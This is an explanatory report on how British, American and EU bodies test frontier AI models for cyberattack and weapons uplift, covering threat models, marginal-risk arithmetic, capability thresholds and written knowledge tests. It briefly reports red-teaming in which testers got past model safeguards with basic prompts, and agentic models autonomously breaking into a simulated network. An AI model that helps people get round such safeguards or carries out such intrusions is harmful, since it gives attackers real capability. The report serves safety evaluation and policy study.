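# How governments assess whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons

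## What governments test AI models for, and which bodies do it

Several governments run their own tests on advanced AI models to find out whether the models make it easier to attack computer networks or to build biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. In December 2026, for instance, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two models from the American company OpenAI had broken into a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

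Most of the models tested are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can then answer questions, explain procedures and write code. Governments concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. They worry mainly about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An attacker could use a model as an adviser, asking it questions and acting on the answers. An attacker could also run the model as an agent, giving it a goal and tools such as a command line or a web browser, then letting it work through many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI's models worked as agents in the December test.

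Developers release models with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. These interfere with testing, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. Developers therefore often give government testers a safeguards-off version, a copy with some or all of these protections disabled. AISI tested the OpenAI models this way, and it cautions in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on.

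That caution matters less for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Results from testing an open-weight model without safeguards are therefore fairly close to what a determined user could get from it.

### Capability, uplift and the likelihood of harm

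A test of what a tool can do does not show how much it helps a particular person or how much harm will follow. Suppose a shop starts selling an electric lock pick. Trying it on twenty common front-door locks and counting how many open would measure its capability. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with the tool over what the same person could do with the other tools available. A burglar who already owns a crowbar gains a quieter entry and perhaps little else, while a teenager who has never forced a door may gain a great deal. The number of additional burglaries also depends on whether the shop checks its customers, how many of them want to burgle anyone, and how many houses have alarms, so the burglary rate might not change even if the pick opens all twenty locks.

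AISI's early work on AI models shows how the three can be confused. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a project with the security company Trail of Bits on whether language models make it easier for a novice to carry out a cyberattack. Trail of Bits divided an attack into small tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or smuggling data out, and scored models on each task against the performance of experts. AISI concluded that models might help novices with a limited number of tasks. It based this claim about uplift on evidence about capability. AISI pointed out that the scores rested on expert judgement and that the project did not measure how people manage without a model.

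The same document also reports findings that relate more directly to uplift. Web search and language models gave users broadly the same information, though the models were sometimes faster and in some cases could coach a user or troubleshoot a problem in a way that search could not. The models were also often wrong, so a novice who trusted one might end up worse off than with a search engine, which would be negative uplift. In a project with the company Faculty AI, users got past the models' safeguards immediately with basic prompts. These findings concern the models of 2023 and don't show how much current ones help.

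Sources also disagree somewhat about what uplift means. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines it as the assistance a model gives beyond the user's existing knowledge. On that definition, information counts as uplift even if the user could have looked it up in ten minutes. AISI compares a model with existing tools such as internet search. This seems the better comparison for policy, because people would still have search engines if the model were withheld. It is also harder, because it requires trials with people. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which is later than the 2024 document, still lists as future work a study comparing less-skilled people with and without AI on cyber tasks. The institute had already built more than 80 automated cyber tests by then.

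The December result also measures capability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He did think it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He based that judgement partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, which testing a model cannot reveal.

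### AISI and its partners in Britain

The British government launched AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and now describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. Besides weapons and hacking, its research agenda covers fraud and other crime, manipulation, and AI systems that escape human control. AISI deliberately left the details of its work on dangerous science out of the agenda.

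The 2024 document on evaluations remains a useful account of how the institute goes about testing. It lists four methods:

- Automated question sets, which AISI calls broad but shallow. They give a rough reading of a model's abilities and suggest where to look harder.
- Red-teaming, in which specialists spend time with a model, testing what it can do and trying to break its safeguards.
- Human uplift evaluations, which compare what people could do with a model against what they could do with existing tools.
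- Agent evaluations, which test models that plan, use tools and act with some independence.

AISI cannot test every model, so it chooses which to test by estimated risk, using rough indicators such as the computing power used to train a model and how widely it will be available. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can tailor a model to the tests, and it aims to publish only some of its results. It does not certify any model as safe. AISI also states that it is not a regulator and that developers are responsible for release decisions, so a worrying result does not by itself prevent a model's release.

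For its cyber work, AISI relies on the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Together with other security partners, they identify seriously damaging attacks that AI might make possible. AISI then works out which abilities a model would need for each. The NCSC also helped review the security design of the simulated network in the December test. AISI's other partners include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and, for criminal misuse, the Home Office.

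### The American centre and the agencies around it

The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest name uses "super intelligence" because it is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

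The centre still tests AI models under its new name. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release, describes it as the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none.

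The centre does this on a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the centre hired a director who was gone within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

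The centre's independence is also now in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had become involved in supervising the centre's staff through an informal reporting arrangement. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a similar account from the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Neither effect is visible from outside yet, and the centre publishes so little that either would be hard to detect.

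Because a standards agency employs few weapons specialists, the centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which has brought together experts from across the government since November 2024. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists its members as the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The article wrongly dates the taskforce's creation to May 2026.

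The Department of Energy matters most for nuclear weapons. One of its branches, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), looks after the American stockpile, and the department's national laboratories employ the scientists who design and maintain the warheads. Much of what they know is secret by law, so only people with the right clearance can judge whether a model's answer reveals something it should not. The department also has a more open testing tool, Stormbreaker, which covers both attack and defence and is meant for electricity companies and other operators of critical infrastructure. They can use it to change one part of an AI set-up at a time and measure the effect, or to make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails.

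### The European Union and other countries

The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024. Unlike AISI, the office is a regulator. It enforces the EU's AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models, and the Act allows it to evaluate those models itself. Other countries, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, have their own institutes, and several of these work with the British and American bodies through an international network.

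### Why governments test when developers already do

Developers run many of the same kinds of test and know their own models better than any outsider, but they usually lack secret information about the threat. A company's biologist can check a model's answer against the published literature. An intelligence service might know whether that answer would solve a problem that has actually held up a hostile group, but the biologist almost certainly does not. This is why the American agreements with developers provide for testing in classified settings, and why AISI works with what it calls the national security community.

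Developers also have a financial interest in the outcome. Some hire outside firms to check their work, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them. Governments are harder to dismiss, but AISI and the American centre have relied on agreements with the same companies to get access to models. The American centre's recent history also suggests that a body independent of industry can still answer to politicians with a stake in the result.

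The strongest reason for governments to test models themselves may be that they can compare models from different companies. Developers test under different conditions, so their published scores often aren't directly comparable, and they are unlikely to give a competitor a version of their model without safeguards. A government body can test every company's models on the same tasks. In July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly tested a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which planned to make it open-weight that month, and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

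Comparing open-weight models with frontier models gives governments an idea of how long they have to prepare. AISI found that V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about as good at cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays near five months, an ability that first appears in a model with safeguards will be free to download without them about five months later. AISI warns that the finding cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that frontier models made afterwards.

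Another reason for governments to keep their own tests is that developers may train on a widely circulated test, deliberately or by accident, and its scores then overstate the model's abilities. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISI, made this argument to FedScoop, and although he has a commercial interest in it, the problem is real.

The DeepLearning.AI article supports standard tests but wants the market, rather than governments, to develop them. It warns that compulsory testing before release would slow American companies down and could be used against open-source competitors. Relying on the market is reasonable for general tests of coding or scientific knowledge, but much less so for nuclear weapons, because a private firm cannot lawfully hold most of the information it would need without the government's permission. The objection about delay is to compulsory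 testing, and a government can test models without holding up their release.

### Kinds of evidence

Governments draw on seven main kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question:

- Threat models, which are descriptions of a feared attack: who might carry it out, by what steps, and where could AI help?
- Written tests: can the model give correct answers about the relevant biology, chemistry or computing?
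- Expert probing: how much useful help can a specialist get out of the model, and how hard is it to get past the safeguards?
- Trials with human participants: how much better do people do with the model than with a search engine alone?
- Hacking tasks: can an agent complete a single step of an attack, such as finding a flaw in a program?
- Simulated networks, or cyber ranges: can an agent link many such steps into a whole attack?
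- Records of real attacks and intelligence assessments: are attackers using AI, and what has it changed?

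## Breaking a feared attack into questions a test can answer

Whether an AI model "helps with cyberattacks" is too vague a question to test. The answer depends on who is using the model, what that person is trying to do, and what skills, money and equipment they already have. A threat model settles these things in advance. (The "model" here is a description of how harm could come about, not a piece of software.)

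### From an actor to a test

Evaluators start by choosing an actor, such as a novice, a person with relevant training, a criminal group or a state, because what counts as help depends on who receives it. A novice might need undergraduate chemistry explained, but a state laboratory wouldn't. A suggestion that saves an expert team six months would be no use to the novice.

They then choose a target harm and a route to it, and divide the route into stages. For weapons, the broad stages are planning, acquisition, production and delivery. For cyberattacks, evaluators can use the Cyber Kill Chain, a seven-stage scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin that runs from reconnaissance to carrying out the intruder's goal. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) draws its seven steps from that scheme and from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of real attackers' techniques, and considers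 what AI adds to traditional methods at each step.

Far more attackers fail at some stages than at others, and evaluators need to know which. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins by estimating the risk when attackers don't use language models. It relies on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and at least one specialist reviews each scenario in full. This approach works better for cyberattacks, which are frequent, than for attempts at mass-casualty weapons, which are so rare that the estimates depend heavily on judgement.

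Assessors can usefully ask where and how AI could help only after they have broken the attack into steps. A model might explain a step, plan it, troubleshoot it when it fails, or do the work itself. If most attempts fail at production, a model that writes excellent plans may change very little, and a test of its planning would be a misleading measure of the danger.

The last step is to design a test for the stage that matters. Researchers can't let participants build real weapons, so they use a harmless task that requires similar skills. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should show that results on this substitute task predict results on similar tasks before drawing conclusions about dangerous ones. They suggest, as an example of a minimum, an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the substitute accounts for more than a quarter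 of the variation in performance on the other task. That is a low bar, and researchers can check it only between tasks that are safe to run, so they must still use judgement to decide whether the results apply to weapons.

### The arithmetic of marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. As a formula:

**change in expected harm = (attempts × probability of success × harm per success, with AI) − (attempts × probability of success × harm per success, without AI)**

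Tests of AI models mostly help estimate the probability that an attempt succeeds. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to cause the harm and think they could, which is more a question for intelligence services. The harm from each success depends on the target and its defences, though a better-planned attack could also do more damage.

Suppose an attacker must pass five stages to succeed. If passing one stage doesn't affect the chance of passing the next, the overall chance of success is the five chances multiplied together.

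| Situation | Chance at each stage | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% at every stage | 3.1% |
| AI helps a lot at one stage | 90% at one, 50% at the other four | 5.6% |
| AI helps somewhat at every stage | 70% at every stage | 16.8% |

Strong help at a single stage almost doubles the overall chance, while moderate help at every stage makes it more than five times as high. An evaluator who tests only one stage could therefore miss the more dangerous of these two models.

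The stages of an attack are rarely equally hard. If an attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of four stages and a 10% chance at the fifth, the overall chance is 6.6%. Help that makes success certain at one of the easy stages raises the overall chance only to 7.3%. Help that raises the chance at the hard stage from 10% to 20% doubles the overall chance to 13.1%, even though the attacker would still usually fail at that stage.

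The other terms of the formula can matter just as much. If there are 20 attempts a year and each success causes 100 casualties, the first two rows of the table imply that help at one stage adds 50 expected casualties a year. If the model also encourages another 20 attempts a year, the increase is about 160, and no test of the model's abilities would detect that difference.

Multiplying the stages together also assumes that the chances at each stage are independent, and in reality they are not. Imagine that half of all attackers are competent, with an 80% chance at every stage, and half are hopeless, with a 20% chance. The average at each stage is still 50%, but 16.4% of attackers succeed at every stage, compared with 3.1% under simple multiplication, because those who pass one stage are mostly competent and so likely to pass the next. AI help is likely to be linked across stages too. A model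 that is good at troubleshooting probably helps at several of them, and an early mistake by the model may ruin everything that follows.

The calculation also assumes only one try per stage. With three independent tries, the chance of passing a stage rises from 50% to 87.5%, although each extra try takes time and gives the police another chance to notice.

Researchers disagree about how to express the result. Vaccaro and colleagues favour a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, because it allows comparison between studies that measure different things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for absolute terms when setting limits on risk, because the same percentage rise means many more extra deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. The ratio also becomes infinite if a person had no chance of success without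 the model, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. An infinite ratio is a sensible warning but a poor measure of risk, because the person's chance with the model might still be one in a million.

### The wording of thresholds

A capability threshold is a rule, based on a threat model, for when stronger precautions are due. Developers write most of these thresholds themselves, and the wording affects what a government tester would have to show.

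OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach Critical, the company's highest level for hacking. It can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The threshold is based on what a model can do by itself rather than on uplift, which is how much more it helps a human attacker than other tools do, so evaluators can test it without a control group. They still have to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended "hardened" is.

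Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are based on who a model could help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes them from version 3.1 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated April 2026. The lower threshold covers individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one covers novel weapons and more capable actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A model could cross either threshold without helping the other group much. Evaluators can fairly easily recruit students to stand in for the first group, but specialists who could stand in for the second are scarce.

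OpenAI and Anthropic have both had trouble confirming that a model falls below a capability threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its tightened security controls. Zhang reports that Anthropic, after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Acting on this kind of uncertainty is cautious, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the model did very well or the tests were too easy to show whether it had reached the threshold.

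The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, sets out voluntary best practices for developers. The institute released the second public draft in January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

In its comments on the draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked for accidental misuse to be given more prominence among the threats. It expects a significant share of misuse to come from well-meaning people, such as someone who follows a model's instructions for a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic. A test built around a determined terrorist would not catch this. Such accidents are unlikely to cause the mass casualties that governments worry about most, which is a reason to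 give them a separate threat model rather than leave them out.

The twelve developers' policies that Zhang compared vary a good deal in how clearly they describe an attacker. The start-up Magic is unusually precise about cyberattacks, describing an attacker who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and at least three describe no attacker. Two companies can therefore both report that a model gives no serious help to low-skilled attackers but mean different people.

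### Attempts to standardise the assumptions

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights try to remove this vagueness for weapons. Their framework sets three things before a study begins.

- **Who takes part.** Participants must have a little relevant knowledge, but not much. For chemistry, they need at least one completed college-level course and must not have finished a degree in the subject. The nuclear group has no minimum.
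- **What they plan.** The attack must aim at 100 or more casualties, and the study must list its stages in advance. The nuclear scenario instead concerned obtaining and moving nuclear material.
- **What counts as uplift.** Experts score written plans without knowing whether AI helped. At least one score must rise by 10% or more of its scale, compared with plans by people using public tools such as search, and the rise must be statistically significant. It must appear both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise one they wrote earlier.

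The framework has three further criteria. Experts must rate at least 10% of the sampled AI-assisted work as expert-level instruction, more than 70% of the plans must have involved technical instruction from the model, and the estimated chance of success must exceed a benchmark taken from real past attempts. A model counts as providing uplift only if it meets every criterion.

The argument for such a strict rule is that the study compares many scores across many stages, and some will differ by chance. Gupta and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend publishing corrected and uncorrected results side by side.

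Their advice seems right for safety decisions, but the requirement for uplift in both writing and revising is harder to defend. Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions in at least one field. Under their rule, a model that greatly helped people draft a plan would not count as giving uplift if it didn't help others improve one.

The only validation so far is one study by the framework's creators. They tested an unreleased model with 527 participants and 67 experts and found material uplift only for radiological weapons. When they retested the model with added safeguards, it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The study shows that a large organisation can put the framework into practice, but not that the verdicts match real danger, since nobody carried out the plans and the 10% and 70% cut-offs for the further criteria came from discussions with experts. Still, the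 separate criteria look useful, because experts rated some of the AI-assisted work as expert-level in all four fields, including the three where the study found no material uplift.

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, deals only with the attacker, but it covers cyberattacks as well as weapons. It describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, facilities and equipment, money, and time. Each attribute has four or five levels, 29 in all. Zhang aims it especially at developers of open-weight models, who have to anticipate every kind of user before release.

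The right test depends on the attacker's profile. A radicalised graduate researcher who works alone already knows the subject, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and recruiting participants with real expertise. A five-person criminal group with good tools but little knowledge of its target calls for a test of whether the model speeds up research on the target. A policy that described both as "moderately capable" would lead to a single test, which would probably be wrong for at least one of them.

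The taxonomy is less well validated than the Amazon framework. Zhang checked it against published criteria for a good taxonomy, but reports no trial in which different evaluators classified the same attacker and compared their answers. Such a trial would be useful because Zhang's own examples don't quite fit the levels. Zhang puts the graduate researcher at the second level of AI skill, which the taxonomy reserves for people who run their own models, although the researcher has little experience beyond consumer chatbots. The evidence behind the time levels also measures different things for different attacks. For weapons, it is how long terrorists spent preparing, and for cyberattacks, it is how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone detected them.

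A more general objection to any common scheme is that organisations worry about different attackers and shouldn't have to agree on one. Zhang replies that a shared vocabulary doesn't require them to agree and makes their disagreements easier to see. This is convincing if evaluators apply the levels consistently.

### Help compared with what?

The formula for marginal risk requires a "without AI" case, and there are several candidates. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests standard tools such as internet search, which is also the comparison in the Amazon study. The objection is that most attackers without the newest model would use last year's model rather than a search engine, so a comparison with search attributes to the newest model help that was already available.

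*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight models with existing proprietary models and other tools. It classes the added risk as minimal if a release only offers what is already cheap and accessible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says that safety frameworks should cover risks where the model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.

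The *Intolerable Risk* recommendations reply that models without adequate safeguards are already widely available, so developers can justify almost anything if every available model counts as a fair comparison. A new open-weight model may also add considerable risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one, because the closed model refuses dangerous requests and its developer can cut off a user. The fair comparison is with the help an attacker could actually get from the closed model.

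Some developers also compare themselves with their competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this idea in some form. The reasoning is that if a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that one, so strict safeguards elsewhere cost money without protecting anybody. OpenAI's policy lets the company weaken its safeguards in response only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has released such a model, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

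Williams and colleagues answer that the reasoning holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely, since models have different strengths. A company also has limited ways to find out how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. Government testers with access to both models can judge this better.

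Another possible baseline is help from a human expert. This is the right comparison for a team that already employs specialists, and a model that only equals them may save time without making anything new possible. But few novices have a chemist willing to help them build a weapon, and a chemist they ask can refuse or call the police, so a model that only matches a good chemist could still help them. Much of the disagreement about baselines goes away once the threat model names an actor, because the baseline is then whatever that actor could realistically use instead of the model.

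The remaining worry is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose, in another invented case, that an attacker's chance of success starts at 3.1% and each new AI model raises it by a fifth over the previous model. After ten releases it is over 19%, yet no single release has added more than about three percentage points, so a developer that acted only on an increase of five points would never have acted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. It notes that European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but established industries like transport have a stable baseline, while the baseline for AI keeps shifting.

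One remedy is to keep comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they are using, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A comparison with 2023 doesn't show what a developer would achieve by withholding its next model, which is an argument for a moving baseline. The fixed baseline is also getting harder to reproduce, because people who have used AI for years still know what they learned from it when they are placed in the group without AI.

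Both comparisons are worth making, because the fixed one tracks how much danger has built up and the moving one helps with a decision about a particular release. But the moving one needs a limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, each can behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. Williams and colleagues think a gradual build-up of danger is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total danger. No single developer has much reason to monitor it, so the job falls to governments.

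## Written tests of biological and chemical knowledge

Evaluators often begin with a written test because a computer can put hundreds of questions to a model and mark the answers quickly. The test measures what the model knows about biology and chemistry, but it doesn't directly measure whether somebody with those answers could make a weapon. Most of the disagreement about written tests is over how much evaluators can infer about that from a score.

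### Writing the questions and setting a human baseline

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe how AISI makes its tests. Specialists write questions that a particular kind of user might put to a chatbot. A question in a novice's words might include a common misconception, which the model must notice to answer well. The writers try to avoid questions that a simple internet search would answer or that may be in models' training data. In AISI's experience, a frequent mistake is to write questions that sound like an exam.

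Each question comes with guidance on what counts as a correct, partially correct or incorrect answer. Other people, or AI models, then try the questions, and the writers revise the questions and guidance together, usually two or three times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that at least two experts from different organisations checked the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of weapons-related knowledge created outside AISI.

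Human specialists also take the test, and their average score becomes the expert baseline. Evaluators have to decide whom to recruit, how long to give them and whether they may search the web. Experts with plenty of time and web access show roughly the best that people can do, while hurried novices are closer to an ordinary user without AI. The way participants are paid also affects scores. AISI found that when it paid a fee per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some people gave short wrong answers to hard questions and moved on, which lowers the baseline and makes the model look better by comparison.

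A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so AISI typically collects five answers to each question and averages the marks. Its testers first work out which instructions and tools help the model answer best, using a separate set of questions so that they don't tune it to the real test.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Multiple-choice tests are much easier to mark. In the WMDP chemistry test that the *Beam* report describes, the testers show the model a question and four options, labelled A to D. The model doesn't have to write anything, because the testers count the letter it assigns the highest probability as its answer. They then check that letter against a key.

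A candidate can score well on a multiple-choice test without knowing much. On a test with four options per question, a candidate who guesses every answer averages 25%, and one who knows half the answers and guesses the rest averages 62.5%. A candidate who can always eliminate two wrong options and guesses between the other two averages 50%.

AISI relies more on open-ended questions, with answers of 100 to 400 words. These are far harder to mark, but they are closer to real use, since people asking a chatbot for help don't supply a list of possible answers. The model also can't find the answer by eliminating wrong options.

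### Marking by a second model

AISI uses a second language model for most of the marking because having experts mark every answer would cost too much. This marker receives the question, the guidance and the answer, and is told to reason step by step and credit nothing outside the guidance. It grades refusals separately so that testers can tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to answer. When AISI tests a new model, experts typically mark 50 of its answers on each test, and the testers check how often the automated marker agrees with the experts and whether it is biased towards some models or against humans.

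One measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Kappa measures how much two markers agree beyond chance. If they agree on 70% of answers and chance alone would produce 40%, kappa is 0.5. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which contains the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) first published results, reported a kappa of 0.52 between the automated marker and humans, compared with 0.8 between the humans themselves. The disagreement was mainly about partial credit, and the automated marker accepted as correct fewer than 1% of the answers that humans had marked incorrect. AISI has since improved the marker. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report 0.75 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, which treats confusing "correct" with "partially correct" as a smaller error than confusing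 "correct" with "incorrect". Because this is a different measure, these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

*SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival test and marking method, argues that automated markers lack specialist knowledge and rely on superficial features of the wording. AISI's guidance reduces this problem because the marker only has to compare an answer with an expert's notes. But the marker may give a low score to a good answer that the expert didn't think of. This will probably happen more often as models' knowledge surpasses that of the people who wrote the guidance.

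### AISI's results from 2024 to 2025

AISI published its first results in May 2024. It had asked five publicly available models, identified only by colours, more than 600 private questions on biology, chemistry and laboratory automation. Most of the models did about as well as experts who had web access and up to an hour per question. One model beat the experts at proposing approaches to advanced biology problems, but some models made up functions when asked for code to run laboratory robots.

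The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two private tests, in biology and chemistry, with more than 280 open-ended questions each. Experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the experts in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry in the third quarter of that year. The best models later scored up to 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, which in biology would mean a score of about 61%.

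Models did better on questions about fixing experiments that had gone wrong. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored about 83%. Models took longer to catch up on questions with images, such as a photograph of a petri dish. They first beat the experts on these in the second quarter of 2025, on two of three tasks. Developers have released considerably stronger models since then, so current scores are probably higher.

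### DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, the first test from its partnership with the American centre, CAISSI. Scale asked the government which area to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The test has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts compiled them, and reviewers with PhD-level training checked them. According to FedScoop, existing tests concentrate on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem's questions are realistic and have ambiguous uses. For example, a process for making a useful substance may also make a dangerous one.

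Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to say whether 67% is high. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, describes the test as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get, but the score of a model tested alone is evidence of its capability rather than of uplift.

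DualChem also reports that models often disagreed with experts about how serious a dual-use question was, and usually answered even questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. Answering may be reasonable, since most people who ask such questions presumably have legitimate reasons, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. More worryingly, Sehwag's team found no tendency for models to refuse more often when they rated the risk high and the benefit low.

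### What a high score leaves open

A person can know how an experiment works and still be unable to do it. AISI cautions that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient". In 2025 it found a similar gap even in computer-based work, when it tested models on plasmid design. This involves assembling small rings of DNA for uses such as genetic engineering. Models could find the right DNA sequences online but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

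The Virology Capabilities Test measures practical skill better than a test of textbook facts does, because its questions are about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on it, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29%, compared with 15% for the older Nova 1.0 Pro. Nova 2.0 Lite therefore beat the average expert but still lost about 70% of the marks, so calling it "better than an expert" makes the result sound more impressive than it is. The test also supplies the details of the failed experiment, whereas a novice in a laboratory would have to notice which details matter, describe them to the model and carry out its advice. Evaluators need laboratory trials to find out whether novices can do that.

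Leaked questions can also inflate a score. OpenAI's MedChemBench, a test of reasoning about drug design, draws on 117 published papers and patents, and the company says it can't rule out that its models had already seen them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026). AISI and Scale keep their questions private to avoid this problem. Evaluators can check for leakage by comparing results on new and existing questions. When AISI did this with hacking challenges in 2024, models performed about as well on its ten new private challenges as on the public ones. However, outsiders can't check whether private questions are any good.

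Other tests have become too easy. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP biology scores for four models, none of them among today's strongest. Three scored between 83% and 86%, with margins of error of about two points, so the test barely separates them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, examined the problem with item response theory. This is a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. In one common version:

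**chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))**

Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. If two models have abilities of 3 and 4, and a is 1, their chances of answering an easy question (b = 0) correctly are 95% and 98%, so the question hardly distinguishes them. On a harder question (b = 3.5), their chances are 38% and 62%.

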